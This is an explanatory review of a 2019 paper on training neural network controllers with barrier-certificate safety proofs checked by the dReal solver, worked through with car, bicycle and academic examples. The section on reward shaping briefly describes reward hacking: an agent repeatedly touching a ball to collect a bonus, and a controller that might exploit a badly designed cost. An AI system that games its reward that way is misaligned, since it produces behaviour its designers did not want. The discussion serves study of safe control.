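# Deshmukh, Kapinski, Yamaguchi and Prokhorov (2019) on learning neural network controllers with safety guarantees

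## What problem does the paper address, and what is a barrier certificate?

*Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees* is about training neural networks to control physical systems such as vehicles and robots. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh of the University of Southern California wrote it with James Kapinski, Tomoya Yamaguchi and Danil Prokhorov of Toyota. They published it in November 2019 as an invited paper at ICCAD, a conference on computer-aided design. They claim that whenever their training procedure succeeds, it produces both a network and a mathematical proof that the system never enters a region the designer has marked as unsafe. They tested the procedure on three small simulated systems, including a car.

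### A car that follows a line

Control engineers divide such a system into a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical part, and differential equations describe how its state changes. The controller is a function that takes the plant's current state and outputs a control input. Together they form the closed loop, a dynamical system that runs with no outside input.

Take a car that drives at constant speed V and should follow a straight line. Two numbers make up its state: d, the distance from the line, and θ, the angle between the line's direction and the car's heading. The control input u is the rate at which the car turns. Writing a prime for the rate of change in time, the plant is

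d′ = V sin θ
θ′ = −u

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, derived these equations from the car's motion in the plane. If θᵥ is the heading, measured clockwise from the y-axis, then x′ = V sin θᵥ, y′ = V cos θᵥ and θᵥ′ = u. For a line with constant direction θᵣ, the angle error is θ = θᵣ − θᵥ, so θ′ = −u. The distance error is d = −x cos θᵣ + y sin θᵣ. Differentiating it gives V(sin θᵣ cos θᵥ − cos θᵣ sin θᵥ), which is V sin θ. (The 2019 paper calls θ the angle of the front wheels, but in the equations it is the heading error.)

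The controller is a neural network with two inputs, d and θ, and one output, u. Reinforcement learning sets its weights by repeatedly simulating the car, scoring the run and adjusting the weights. Tuncali and colleagues scored each run by adding up 100d² + 100,000θ² + 100u² over the time steps, plus a penalty for finishing far from the end of the path. They then used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES to search for weights that gave a low total. With ten neurons in its hidden layer, the network has 41 weights and biases.

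A low score means that the car behaved well on the scored runs, but safety is a much stronger claim. In the 2019 version of the problem, the car may start anywhere with d between −1 and 1 and θ between −π/16 and π/16, and every state with d outside ±5 or θ outside ±π/2 counts as unsafe. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory from any of these starting states ever reaches an unsafe state. There are infinitely many starting states and every simulation has to end, so even a thousand good runs can't rule out an unsafe trajectory from a state that wasn't sampled, or a failure after the simulation ends.

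One alternative is reachability analysis, which computes an enclosure of all the states the system can reach. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists reachability analysis, simulation and barrier certificates as the existing approaches. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that enclosures are always somewhat too big, and that the excess can build up the further ahead one computes. This is a problem when the claim concerns all future time. Barrier certificates do not require computing trajectories.

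### The barrier argument

A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B that assigns a number to every state. Write the plant as x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x now stands for the whole state, f is the plant's own motion and g gives the directions in which the input pushes. With a neural network η as the controller, u = η(x). Deshmukh and his co-authors require three things of B:

- B(x) < 0 at every initial state
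- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)η(x)) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0

The expression in the last line is the Lie derivative of B, which is the gradient of B multiplied by the velocity of the state. By the chain rule, it equals the rate at which B changes along the trajectory through x.

These conditions guarantee safety. Suppose a trajectory starts at an initial state and reaches an unsafe one. B changes continuously along the trajectory from negative to positive, so there is a first time t at which B equals zero. B is negative just before t, so its rate of change at t cannot be negative. But the condition on states where B = 0 makes that rate strictly negative, so no such trajectory exists.

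A barrier certificate B makes the set where B ≤ 0 forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts inside the set stays inside. The proof doesn't require solving the differential equation and has no time limit. As Wang and colleagues put it, a certificate replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition at each point.

The strict inequality on the boundary matters because a weaker one can let the system cross from negative to positive B. Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), which brought the method to safety verification, required only that the Lie derivative be at most zero where B = 0. Suppose a point moves along a line with x′ = 1, and let B = x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where the Lie derivative is 3x² = 0, so the weaker condition holds, but the point still travels from x = −1, where B is negative, to x =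 1, where it is positive. The underlying theorem, which Nagumo proved in the 1940s, needs the gradient of B to be non-zero on the boundary, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues explain in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). A strict inequality guarantees this, since a zero gradient would make the Lie derivative zero. Tuncali and colleagues had already used the strict form in 2018, and *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) uses it too.

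Prajna and Jadbabaie also gave a version in which B must not increase along trajectories anywhere in the state space. Certificates of this kind form a convex set, so standard optimization methods can search for them directly. But trajectories must then stay inside every sublevel set of B they enter, not only the one needed to prove safety, and many safe systems have no simple B that meets this condition.

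### Control barrier functions

The conditions above presuppose a controller. If the certificate is to come first, as it does in the 2019 paper, one needs to know whether any controller could satisfy them for a given B. The paper's Example 3.2 is a case where none can. The state has two coordinates, and the plant is

x₁′ = x₁ + k
x₂′ = x₂

where k is whatever the controller outputs. The candidate is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, whose zero set is the unit circle. The only initial state is the origin, and states with B ≥ 10 are unsafe, so the circle separates the two properly. Along a trajectory B changes at the rate 2x₁² + 2x₂² + 2x₁k. At the point (0, 1) the last term vanishes and B rises at rate 2, whatever k is. The input can only push sideways there, along the circle, while the plant's own motion carries the state straight out.

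No other choice of B would work in this example. Any certificate must be negative at the origin, and therefore also at some nearby point with x₂ slightly above zero. From there x₂ grows exponentially whatever the controller does, and the state ends up in the unsafe region. Yet the origin itself is a safe place to start, because x₂ stays at zero and a controller such as k = −2x₁ holds x₁ at zero as well. So the absence of a certificate does not show that a system is unsafe. Here no certificate exists because even a tiny disturbance to x₂ can send the state into the unsafe region.

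A control barrier function (CBF) is a B that passes this kind of test before anyone has picked a controller. The rate of change of B splits into a part from the plant's own motion, L_f B = ∇B · f, and a part from the input, L_g B · u, with L_g B = ∇B · g. Where L_g B is not zero, some input makes B fall, provided the input may be large enough. Where L_g B is zero the input has no effect on B, and the plant's own motion must already make it fall. Definition 3.4 of the paper accordingly requires that B separate the initial from the unsafe states and that

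L_g B(x) = 0 implies L_f B(x) < 0.

For the car, the candidate B = d² + 4θ² − 4, whose boundary is an upright ellipse around the origin, fails this condition. Steering acts only on θ, so it cannot affect B's rate of change where ∂B/∂θ = 8θ is zero, which is when the car runs parallel to the line. On the boundary this happens at d = ±2, where L_f B = 2d · V sin 0 = 0, but L_f B must be negative there. Adding a cross term tilts the ellipse and gives B = d² + 2dθ + 4θ² − 4. Steering now has no effect on B's rate of change where θ = −d/4. On the boundary, these states lie at d ≈ ±2.31, where the car is already heading back towards the line and B falls at a rate of about 1.9V without help from the controller. The tilted ellipse also contains all the initial states and none of the unsafe ones, so this B is a usable barrier for the car.

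Taken literally, though, this ellipse also fails Definition 3.4, because the definition places no restriction on x and so covers the states inside the barrier. At the centre, d = θ = 0, B has its minimum and its gradient is zero. Both L_g B and L_f B are then zero, and the definition requires 0 < 0. The same problem arises whenever the region where B ≤ 0 is closed and bounded and contains an initial state, because B then has a minimum in the region's interior, where the condition fails. All the certificates whose formulas the paper gives have the form xᵀPx − c, with P a matrix and c a constant, and none of them could satisfy the definition for the paper's systems.

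The repair is to impose the implication only where B = 0. The barrier argument uses no other states, so nothing is lost. (The sentence after the definition contains a smaller slip: it gives the safe set as B ≥ 0, where the paper's own convention makes it B ≤ 0.)

Other definitions avoid the problem in different ways. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, whose work the 2019 paper cites for its notion of a CBF, also impose a condition on the interior in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), but a looser one. If we reverse the sign of their function to match B, the condition is that some input must keep the rate of change of B at or below α(−B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may rise quite fast deep inside the safe set, but the allowed rate shrinks to zero at the boundary. At a minimum of B the rate of change is zero, so the condition becomes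 0 ≤ α(−B), which is true. Braun and Kellett, in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, use a definition that replaces the strict inequality with L_f B ≤ 0, which also holds at a minimum.

### From checking a controller to training one

The 2019 paper grew out of work that took the steps in the opposite order. In 2018, Tuncali, Kapinski, Hisahiro Ito and Deshmukh started with a car controller already trained by reinforcement learning, then searched for a barrier certificate for it.

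Deshmukh and colleagues simulated the closed loop from random starting states. They then chose a quadratic function W with unknown coefficients and required it to be positive and decreasing along the simulated runs. These requirements are linear in the coefficients, so a linear programming solver can find values that meet them. The runs cover only a sample of states, so the resulting W was just a candidate. They used dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, to search for a state outside the initial set where W fails to decrease. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", that proves no such state exists. Otherwise it returns a possible counterexample, which may be a false alarm. They simulated from that state, added the resulting constraints and solved the linear program again.

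The check had to leave out the initial set, because W must reach its minimum somewhere and cannot decrease at that point. Once a candidate W had passed, they looked for a level ℓ at which the ellipse W = ℓ encloses all the initial states and none of the unsafe ones, and confirmed both with dReal. The certificate is B = W − ℓ.

Tuncali and colleagues ran the procedure on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons. The figures are averages over 30 runs with different random seeds.

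| Neurons | Rounds to find W | Seconds per dReal check of W | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 55 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

The times do not increase steadily with network size. The 300-neuron case took almost five times as long as the 1,000-neuron case. Nearly all of that time was spent in dReal, whose search relies on heuristics that sometimes perform badly. Tuncali and colleagues interpreted the table as evidence that the method scales well with the number of neurons. That seems fair for this car, but the plant has only two state variables and the path in the proof is a straight line. They cautioned that they had not applied the technique to real designs.

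The method also had no way to improve a controller. If the linear program had no solution, or the rounds ran out, the procedure stopped without a conclusion. The controller might have been unsafe, or a quadratic W might have been too simple to show that it was safe. For future work, the four listed algorithms that would train the network and satisfy safety guarantees at the same time. Deshmukh had the same goal in a talk at SYNT 2018, a workshop on program synthesis. The abstract of *Synthesizing safe AI-based controllers for cyber-physical systems* (2018) mentions a technique that might scale to thousands of neurons, and ends with a roadmap towards controllers that are correct by design.

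The 2019 paper carries out that plan by fixing B and searching for the controller, instead of fixing the controller and searching for B. The designer supplies B after checking that it is a control barrier function. The search then adjusts the network's weights until dReal confirms that B decreases along the system's trajectories at every point where B = 0. Any counterexample is a state where the current controller violates this condition, and the next round of training can use it.

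## How does the training method work?

With B fixed, Deshmukh and colleagues alternate between an optimiser, which searches for network weights in simulation, and dReal.

### The loop

The designer supplies a model of the plant, a control barrier function B, a performance cost μ, the initial states, limits on the weights and biases, and a maximum number of rounds. Algorithm 1 of the paper then runs as follows:

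1. Draw random weights and biases within the limits.
2. For each starting state in a finite set X, simulate the closed loop up to a time T. The cost of the run is μ plus a penalty for breaking the barrier condition.
3. Search for the weights that make the highest of these costs as low as possible.
4. Run dReal to check the barrier condition for the new controller.
5. If dReal proves that the condition holds, return the controller. Otherwise add the counterexample to X and go back to step 2. If the rounds run out, report failure.

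dReal checks only the condition on states where B = 0, because the choice of B already settles the other two. The counterexamples therefore lie on or very near the boundary of the barrier, often far from any initial state, and the next round simulates runs that start there. The pseudocode doesn't explain how to choose the first members of X.

### Where the barrier function comes from

The loop can't start without B, and the paper describes three ways to find it. The first is sum-of-squares optimisation, which works when B and the plant's equations are polynomials and polynomial inequalities describe the allowed states and inputs. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, so the optimiser looks for coefficients that let the required inequalities be written in that form.

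The car's equations contain sin θ, so they don't qualify as they stand. In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, Preciado (2026) mentions that a pendulum's equations can be made to qualify by treating the sine and cosine of the angle as two separate variables whose squares add up to 1. The same method would work for the car.

For other plants, a solver can search for coefficients of B that make the conditions hold at every state. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) presents a solver for problems of this form. It keeps a box of possible coefficient values, searches for a state where some of those values violate the conditions, and removes them from the box.

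In the last option, a user who knows the system well enough proposes B, and dReal confirms that it is a control barrier function. All three of the paper's tests used this option, rather than finding B by sum-of-squares optimisation or with a solver. For one test, Deshmukh and his co-authors approximated the plant by a linear system and took B from a standard stability proof for that system.

A control barrier function may still require inputs stronger than the system allows. The paper therefore gives a stricter test, in which some input within the allowed range must decrease B. As printed, this test has the same flaw as Definition 3.4 and should apply only to states where B = 0.

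### The two penalties

The paper's "maximal" penalty depends only on the starting state:

(1 + max(0, dB/dt))^(2ℓ) − 1

The penalty is zero when B is falling or constant and grows quickly as B rises faster. The designer picks the whole number ℓ so that the penalty outweighs the performance cost. This works when B rises quickly but not when it rises slowly. If B rises at a rate of 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 with ℓ = 1 and still only 0.22 with ℓ = 10. Optimisation could therefore produce a controller that drives slightly better but lets B rise slowly. The penalty also applies to starting states well inside the barrier, where a rise in B does no harm.

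The "exponential" penalty compares B at the start of a run, x₀, with B a short time Δ later, at x_Δ:

exp(B(x_Δ) + (Δ − 1)B(x₀))

It comes from the looser barrier condition of Xu and colleagues, which in its simplest form is dB/dt ≤ −B. Replacing the derivative by a difference over the time Δ gives

(B(x_Δ) − B(x₀)) / Δ ≤ −B(x₀)

and multiplying by Δ and collecting terms gives

B(x_Δ) + (Δ − 1)B(x₀) ≤ 0.

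The penalty is the exponential of the left-hand side, so it exceeds 1 exactly when the bound is violated.

The bound appears in the paper with the wrong sign, as dB/dt < B. This version would require B to fall fastest at its minimum, where it can't fall at all. Rearranging it would give B(x_Δ) − (1 + Δ)B(x₀) < 0, which doesn't match the penalty. The penalty is correct.

### What dReal's answers mean

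To check a controller, the tool gives dReal this query:

B(x) = 0 and dB/dt > −ε

with ε = 10⁻⁴ in all the tests. dReal starts from a box of possible states, discards the parts that cannot contain a solution, and cuts the rest in half. It repeats this until nothing is left or until it reaches a box so small that it can't usefully go on.

No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind exactly once sines are involved. The way out, which Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, worked out for formulas whose variables have bounds, is to allow a small error δ in one direction only. The solver then gives one of two answers:

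- **"Unsatisfiable"** proves that B falls at a rate of at least ε wherever B = 0.
- **"δ-satisfiable"** means that a slightly relaxed query has a solution. The relaxed version of B = 0, for example, is |B| ≤ δ. This is why a counterexample can be a false alarm.

If the margin ε were zero, the query would rule out only positive rates of change in B, so a controller that held B constant at some boundary point would pass.

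When dReal returns "δ-satisfiable", the tool uses the centre of dReal's final box as the counterexample. The paper's account of Algorithm 1 describes this as a point where B = 0 and B is rising, but dReal doesn't guarantee either property. Kong and colleagues avoid false counterexamples by requiring a violation of at least a certain size and setting the solver's tolerance below it, but an "unsatisfiable" result then proves the condition only up to that margin. Deshmukh and colleagues instead accept possible false counterexamples so that "unsatisfiable" proves the condition without a margin. This is better for a safety proof because a false counterexample can waste a round of training but can't let an unsafe controller through.

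For controllers that act in discrete time steps, the paper replaces the query with a check that every state with B ≤ 0 leads to another such state. dReal then must search the whole region inside the barrier as well as its boundary.

### A worked example

The paper doesn't print the numbers in its barrier function for the car, so the following ones are an illustration and not the authors' own. Let V = 1 and

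B = d² + 2dθ + 9θ² − 16.

The ellipse B = 0 reaches |d| = 4.24 and |θ| = 1.41, so it fits inside the paper's safe box (|d| ≤ 5, |θ| ≤ π/2), and B is below −14 at all the initial states. With the car's equations d′ = sin θ and θ′ = −u,

dB/dt = 2(d + θ) sin θ − 2(d + 9θ)u.

Steering has no effect on B where d = −9θ. On the ellipse, this happens at d = ±4.24, θ = ∓0.47. B still falls there at a rate of about 3.4, so it is usable.

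Suppose the first round of training produces u = tanh(d), a network with a single neuron that steers by distance alone. From the initial box it looks fairly good: the maximal penalty with ℓ = 1 is never above about 3.4. But consider d = −√2, θ = √2, which lies on the ellipse. The car is driving towards the line at an angle of 81°, and because d is still negative the controller keeps turning it further in the same direction. Here d + θ = 0, so only the steering term is left:

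dB/dt = −16√2 · tanh(−√2) ≈ 20.1

The maximal penalty is (1 + 20.1)² − 1 ≈ 444. Once this state is in X, the optimiser can't ignore it.

The exponential penalty reacts much more weakly. With Δ = 0.01 it is about 1.22 at this state, compared with 0.80 for the successful controller below. Deshmukh et al. don't report their value of Δ, though they used this penalty for the car whenever the network had tanh-type neurons.

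Now let u = tanh(d + 9θ), which also takes the heading into account. To see that it passes, write y = d + θ. The ellipse becomes y² + 8θ² = 16, and

dB/dt = 2y sin θ − 2(y + 8θ) tanh(y + 8θ).

If y and θ have the same sign, or one of them is zero, the first term is at most 2|yθ|, which never exceeds 5.66 on the ellipse. In the second term, |y + 8θ| is at least 4, so this term subtracts at least 8 tanh 4 ≈ 7.99. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 2.33. If y and θ have opposite signs, the first term is negative and the second can't be positive, so B also falls. Evaluating the formula around the whole ellipse shows that B falls at a rate of at least about 3.4, far more than ε requires. With a small enough δ, dReal would return "unsatisfiable" and the loop would stop.

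The rejected controller, u = tanh(d), is in fact safe from every initial state. Under it, ln(cosh d) + 1 − cos θ stays constant along each trajectory. This quantity is at most 0.453 in the initial box, so |d| stays below 1.03 and |θ| below 1. The car weaves around the line forever and never comes near the edge of the safe box. The counterexample shows that the controller can't keep the car inside the ellipse from every point on it, which is a stronger requirement than safety from the initial box. Choosing another B wouldn't help, because these trajectories are closed loops, and a loop that crosses the boundary inwards must also cross it outwards, which the condition forbids.

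### Does training ever make the controller worse?

According to Remark 3.1 of the paper, training is monotonic, meaning the controller doesn't get less safe from one round to the next. The argument is that every old counterexample stays in X and the optimiser minimises the worst cost over X. If that worst cost is low, the penalty must be low at every old counterexample.

The optimiser is not guaranteed to find weights with a low worst-case cost, and if it doesn't, the new controller may violate the condition at old counterexamples as well as new ones. The worst-case cost also includes μ, so a run that starts far from the line may have a high cost however well the car drives. Any smaller penalty elsewhere in X then has no effect on the maximum. X also contains only finitely many points, so new weights that satisfy the condition at all of them can still violate it at a boundary state where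 the old weights satisfied it.

The loop can also stall. The maximal penalty is zero once B stops rising, but dReal checks that B falls at a rate of at least ε. A controller that meets the first condition but not the second fails verification without being penalized, and adding the counterexample to X doesn't change its penalty. Preciado analyses this failure in a similar loop, which learns certificates showing that nearby trajectories converge. Training with a larger margin than the verifier needs prevents the failure, but in Preciado's polynomial experiments it didn't increase the number of certified results within the tested budgets. In the 2019 paper, ε is 10⁻⁴, so the gap between the two conditions is narrow, and the performance cost or the randomness of the search may move the weights out of it.

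Only the maximum set by the user limits the number of rounds. The paper's successful runs took between 2 and 47 rounds. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) notes that earlier solver-based loops for stability proofs were also not guaranteed to terminate.

Such guarantees exist for more restricted problems. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) searches for a function that is a weighted sum of fixed terms. Each counterexample removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining candidates, so the number of rounds grows at most linearly with the number of weights. Preciado's bound assumes that the verifier checks a finite grid and that the learner satisfies the training margin at every point collected so far. Each failed check then adds a new grid point, so there can't be more failed checks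 than grid points. Neither argument applies to the 2019 method, because the network's output isn't linear in its weights and dReal can return counterexamples from a continuous boundary.

There is some evidence that the starting point matters in practice. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a pole on a cart and for a flying robot. None of their runs succeeded on either system when they used counterexamples without an earlier training stage, but with that stage, all the cart runs ended in a formal proof. They had to learn the certificate as well as the controller, which is harder than learning only a controller for a fixed B, as the 2019 method does. However, the 2019 loop also starts from random weights, so a poor start could hurt it in the same way.

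Another option is to train on whole regions instead of single points. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes "certified training", which uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective. For a quadrotor, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### Reward shaping and the choice of optimiser

Deshmukh and his co-authors also say that their penalty gives better reward shaping for safety-critical systems. Reward shaping means adding a term to the reward to guide learning. They connect reward shaping to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. One known remedy leaves the best policy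 unchanged by restricting the added term to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores states, s and s′ are successive states and γ is the discount factor. A safety penalty, however, has to change the best policy whenever that policy is unsafe.

Deshmukh et al. argue that other shaping methods need demonstrations or expert knowledge, while their penalty follows directly from the safety conditions. But the penalty also needs B, which came from expert knowledge in all the tests. They report no comparison with another form of shaping or with training without the penalty.

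*CBF-RL* (2025) gives an example of such a comparison. It trains one policy with a barrier term in the reward, one with a filter that corrects unsafe actions, one with both and one with neither. Only the policy trained with both reached the goal once the filter was off. The strength of a penalty is also hard to set. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that a badly tuned penalty may fail to prevent violations or may make the controller too cautious.

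In the 2019 method, dReal protects against unsafe reward hacking by rejecting any network that scores well on X but breaks the barrier condition elsewhere. This check doesn't measure performance, so a controller could still exploit a badly designed μ while staying inside the barrier.

According to the paper, any model-free deep reinforcement learning method could do the training. Its own tool uses a particle swarm, in which many candidate sets of weights move through the search space towards the best ones found so far. The swarm needs only the objective value of each candidate, so a worst case over X is no harder to use than an average. Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so switching to it would remove the worst-case objective that Remark 3.1 depends on. The maximal penalty also isn't model-free, because computing dB/dt from its formula requires the plant's equations.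 The exponential penalty needs only B and the next state, so it would be easier to combine with a model-free method.

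## What did the tests prove, and under which assumptions?

Deshmukh and colleagues implemented their training loop in a Matlab tool called Miyagi, which combines a small neural network library with Matlab's simulator and an interface to dReal. They report trying it on four systems. It found verified controllers for the car and two systems with three state variables, but failed on a pole balanced on a moving cart.

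### The three systems

The car and its initial and unsafe states are the same as in the earlier sections. A figure in the paper shows one car controller over four rounds of training. dReal finds points on the ellipse B = 0 where trajectories leave the ellipse, and after the next round the trajectories through those points turn inwards.

The second system is an academic model that doesn't represent any particular machine:

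x₁′ = x₃ + 8x₂
x₂′ = −x₂ + x₃
x₃′ = −x₃ − x₁² + u

Each state variable starts between −0.2 and 0.2, and anything beyond ±2 is unsafe. This is the test in which B came from a linear approximation of the plant. Deshmukh and his co-authors found a Lyapunov function for the approximation, a function that decreases along trajectories, which proves stability. They verified that one of its level sets gave a control barrier function for the full model, but they don't print the function. The linear approximation must have included some feedback, because with u = 0 every point on the x₁ axis stays at rest in it, so no function could decrease there.

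In the third system, a controller keeps a bicycle upright by turning the handlebars. The states are the tilt x₁, the rate of tilt x₂ and the handlebar angle x₃, and the input u is the speed at which the handlebars turn. With the paper's values for mass, height, wheelbase, speed and gravity, the equations become

x₁′ = x₂
x₂′ = 30 sin x₁ + 300 cos x₁ tan x₃ + 30a (cos x₁ / cos² x₃) u
x₃′ = u

The paper gives no value for the constant a. The model comes from a control course at KTH, a Swedish university. A 2002 KTH exam, *Nonlinear Control, 2E1262*, uses the same equations but describes a only as a positive constant. All three states start within ±π/30 and must stay within ±π/3.

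### Results

In the table, "tansig" is Matlab's name for a form of tanh. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Parameters are the weights and biases that the optimiser sets.

| System | Hidden layers × neurons | Activation | Parameters | Rounds | Optimiser (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 × 10 | tansig | 41 | 2 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car | 2 × 5 | tansig | 51 | 2 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
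| Car | 3 × 5 | tansig | 81 | 4 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Car | 1 × 10 | ReLU | 41 | 2 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Academic | 1 × 10 | ReLU | 51 | 37 | 1,152 | 307 |
| Academic | 2 × 5 | tansig | 56 | 47 | 1,553 | 192 |
| Bicycle | 2 × 10 | tansig | 161 | 35 | 175 | 699 |

Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the technique scales well with the number of layers and neurons. Their evidence comes mainly from the car, where dReal's time rises from 7.6 to 13.4 seconds as the network grows from 41 to 81 parameters. These times are probably totals over all rounds, in which case the increase comes from the extra rounds, since dReal took 3.8 seconds per round for the smallest network and 3.4 for the largest. That is encouraging, but all of these networks are tiny. The bicycle network is twice as large as the biggest car network and took about 20 seconds per round, but the bicycle also has one more state and more complicated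 equations, so we can't tell from the table how much of the extra time is due to network size.

The 2018 study had verified car controllers with up to 1,000 neurons, which is better evidence of how well dReal scales, but those controllers were already trained. To train a controller with 1,000 neurons, Miyagi's particle swarm would have to search over 4,001 parameters, 25 times as many as in its largest test.

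They also write that dReal queries dominate the runtime. This is true for the car and the bicycle but not for the academic model, where the optimiser took 79% of the time in one run and 89% in the other. Over all seven rows, the optimiser used more than twice as much time as dReal. It is unclear why the academic model was so slow to train. The optimiser took over 30 seconds per round for that model and only 5 for the bicycle, which has about three times as many parameters. The swarm's settings may be part of the reason, since the authors tuned them only roughly and don't list them.

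Each row appears to be a single run. The starting weights and the swarm are random, so another run could need a very different number of rounds. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* used a different training method on the same academic model, and its five training runs took between 241 and 2,522 seconds. With that much variation, the difference between 37 and 47 rounds in Miyagi's table may be due to chance.

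*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* also doesn't report how well the controllers do their job. It gives neither the performance cost μ used in the tests nor the value that the final controllers reached. A controller can be proven safe and still drive poorly. The first verified car controller stayed within the safe limits but ended up far from the line it was meant to follow.

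The tests also had no baseline without the barrier penalty, so the table can't show how much the penalty helps. The closest comparison of the two penalties is between the two car networks with ten neurons. One used the exponential penalty and the other the maximal penalty, and both needed two rounds, but their activation functions also differed.

### The cart-pole

For the cart-pole, which has four states, Deshmukh and colleagues say only that they could not verify a controller and that dReal was the bottleneck. They don't give the network, the barrier function or the time allowed. They add that the computation their technique requires grows exponentially with the number of states.

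This claim is plausible for a solver that splits boxes. Cutting every axis into 100 pieces gives 10,000 boxes for two states, a million for three and 100 million for four. dReal can discard many large boxes without dividing them, so the actual numbers are lower, but the worst case grows this way. The table is too small to test the claim, since it covers only systems with two or three states.

A failure of this kind is not evidence that a controller is unsafe, or that no safe controller exists. The network may be too small, the optimiser may have missed good weights, B may be unsuitable, or dReal may have run out of time. The loop can also reject a controller that is safe from every initial state, as in the worked example.

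Deshmukh and colleagues expected solvers to improve, but much of the later progress came from replacing them. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues computed linear upper and lower bounds on a network and its gradient over small regions of the state space. Their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two problems where the solver dReal took 635 and 1,820, and it took 25 and 145 seconds on two others where dReal timed out. They also certified a barrier function for a cart-pole. However, they verified neural barrier functions and didn't train controllers, so it remains unclear whether the 2019 loop would now succeed on its own cart-pole.

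Certification can scale to much larger systems if they have a helpful structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 states. Their method applies to discrete-time systems that are monotone, meaning that raising any state or input never lowers any part of the next state.

### What a successful run proves

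If B is a valid control barrier function and dReal returns "unsatisfiable", then by the barrier argument the modelled closed loop is safe for all future time from every initial state and from any other state with B ≤ 0. Mistakes in the simulations or the optimiser can't invalidate this guarantee, though they can produce a bad network.

The proof applies to a model, though, which Deshmukh and colleagues assume is exact. The car's equations, for example, require constant speed and a straight path, so the proof doesn't cover bends. It also guarantees very little room for error, because B only has to fall at a rate of ε = 10⁻⁴ on the boundary.

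The successful controller from the worked example, with B = d² + 2dθ + 9θ² − 16 and a car speed of 1, shows how small this margin is. A side wind that pushes the car sideways at speed w changes dB/dt by 2(d + θ)w. At d = 4.24, θ = −0.47 this is about 7.5w, so a drift of little more than 10⁻⁵ uses up the guaranteed margin. The controller's real margin is far larger, since B would keep falling on the whole ellipse with a drift of 0.4. Repeating the dReal query with a larger ε would reveal this larger margin.

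Deshmukh et al. suggest extending the method to models with bounded uncertainty, where a disturbance can take any value in a given range. dReal would have to treat the disturbance as an additional variable, which could make the queries much slower. They note that random disturbances would need a different proof strategy. They tested neither extension.

The controller must also receive the full state, without noise or delay. For the bicycle, it needs the exact tilt, rate of tilt and handlebar angle at every moment. A real controller would use sensor readings, and errors in them would change the control input and therefore dB/dt.

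The proof also assumes that the controller has no memory and reacts continuously. Tuncali and colleagues thought their earlier approach could also handle recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, but expected harder solver queries. No digital controller reacts continuously, because a computer reads the state at intervals and holds the input constant in between. In the worked example, a car at d = 1, θ = 0 starts turning at a rate of 0.76. If the computer held that input for 2.1 seconds, the car would turn by 1.6 radians, past the safe limit of π/2. Real controllers update far more often, but the proof doesn't include a minimum update rate. The paper's check for discrete-time systems would help if the discrete-time model is accurate and the system also stays safe between updates, but Deshmukh and colleagues didn't test it.

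The method enforces no limit on the input. The paper's definitions restrict inputs to a bounded set, but the output layer of such a network normally applies no bounding function. Limits on the weights don't solve this, because they aren't tied to what a motor can deliver. If the network's output exceeds that, the real closed loop differs from the one in the proof. One remedy is to clip the output inside the network, so the solver checks the clipped controller. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* did this for the car with a limit of ±3.

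Finally, the deployed code has to compute the same function as the one dReal checked. Tuncali and colleagues made this assumption explicit in 2018, after noting that Matlab and dReal may treat exponentials and the network's constants slightly differently. Rounding can also change a result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used effects like this to build classifiers that behaved differently once deployed, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the change. Those networks were deliberately designed to exploit rounding. In a network as small as the car's that wasn't designed this way, rounding errors would normally be well below what ε allows, so this seems a smaller worry than an inexact model.

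### The bicycle's barrier function

The guarantee also holds only if B is valid from the start, because the training loop assumes the first two barrier conditions without checking them. Tuncali and colleagues had checked these conditions with dReal.

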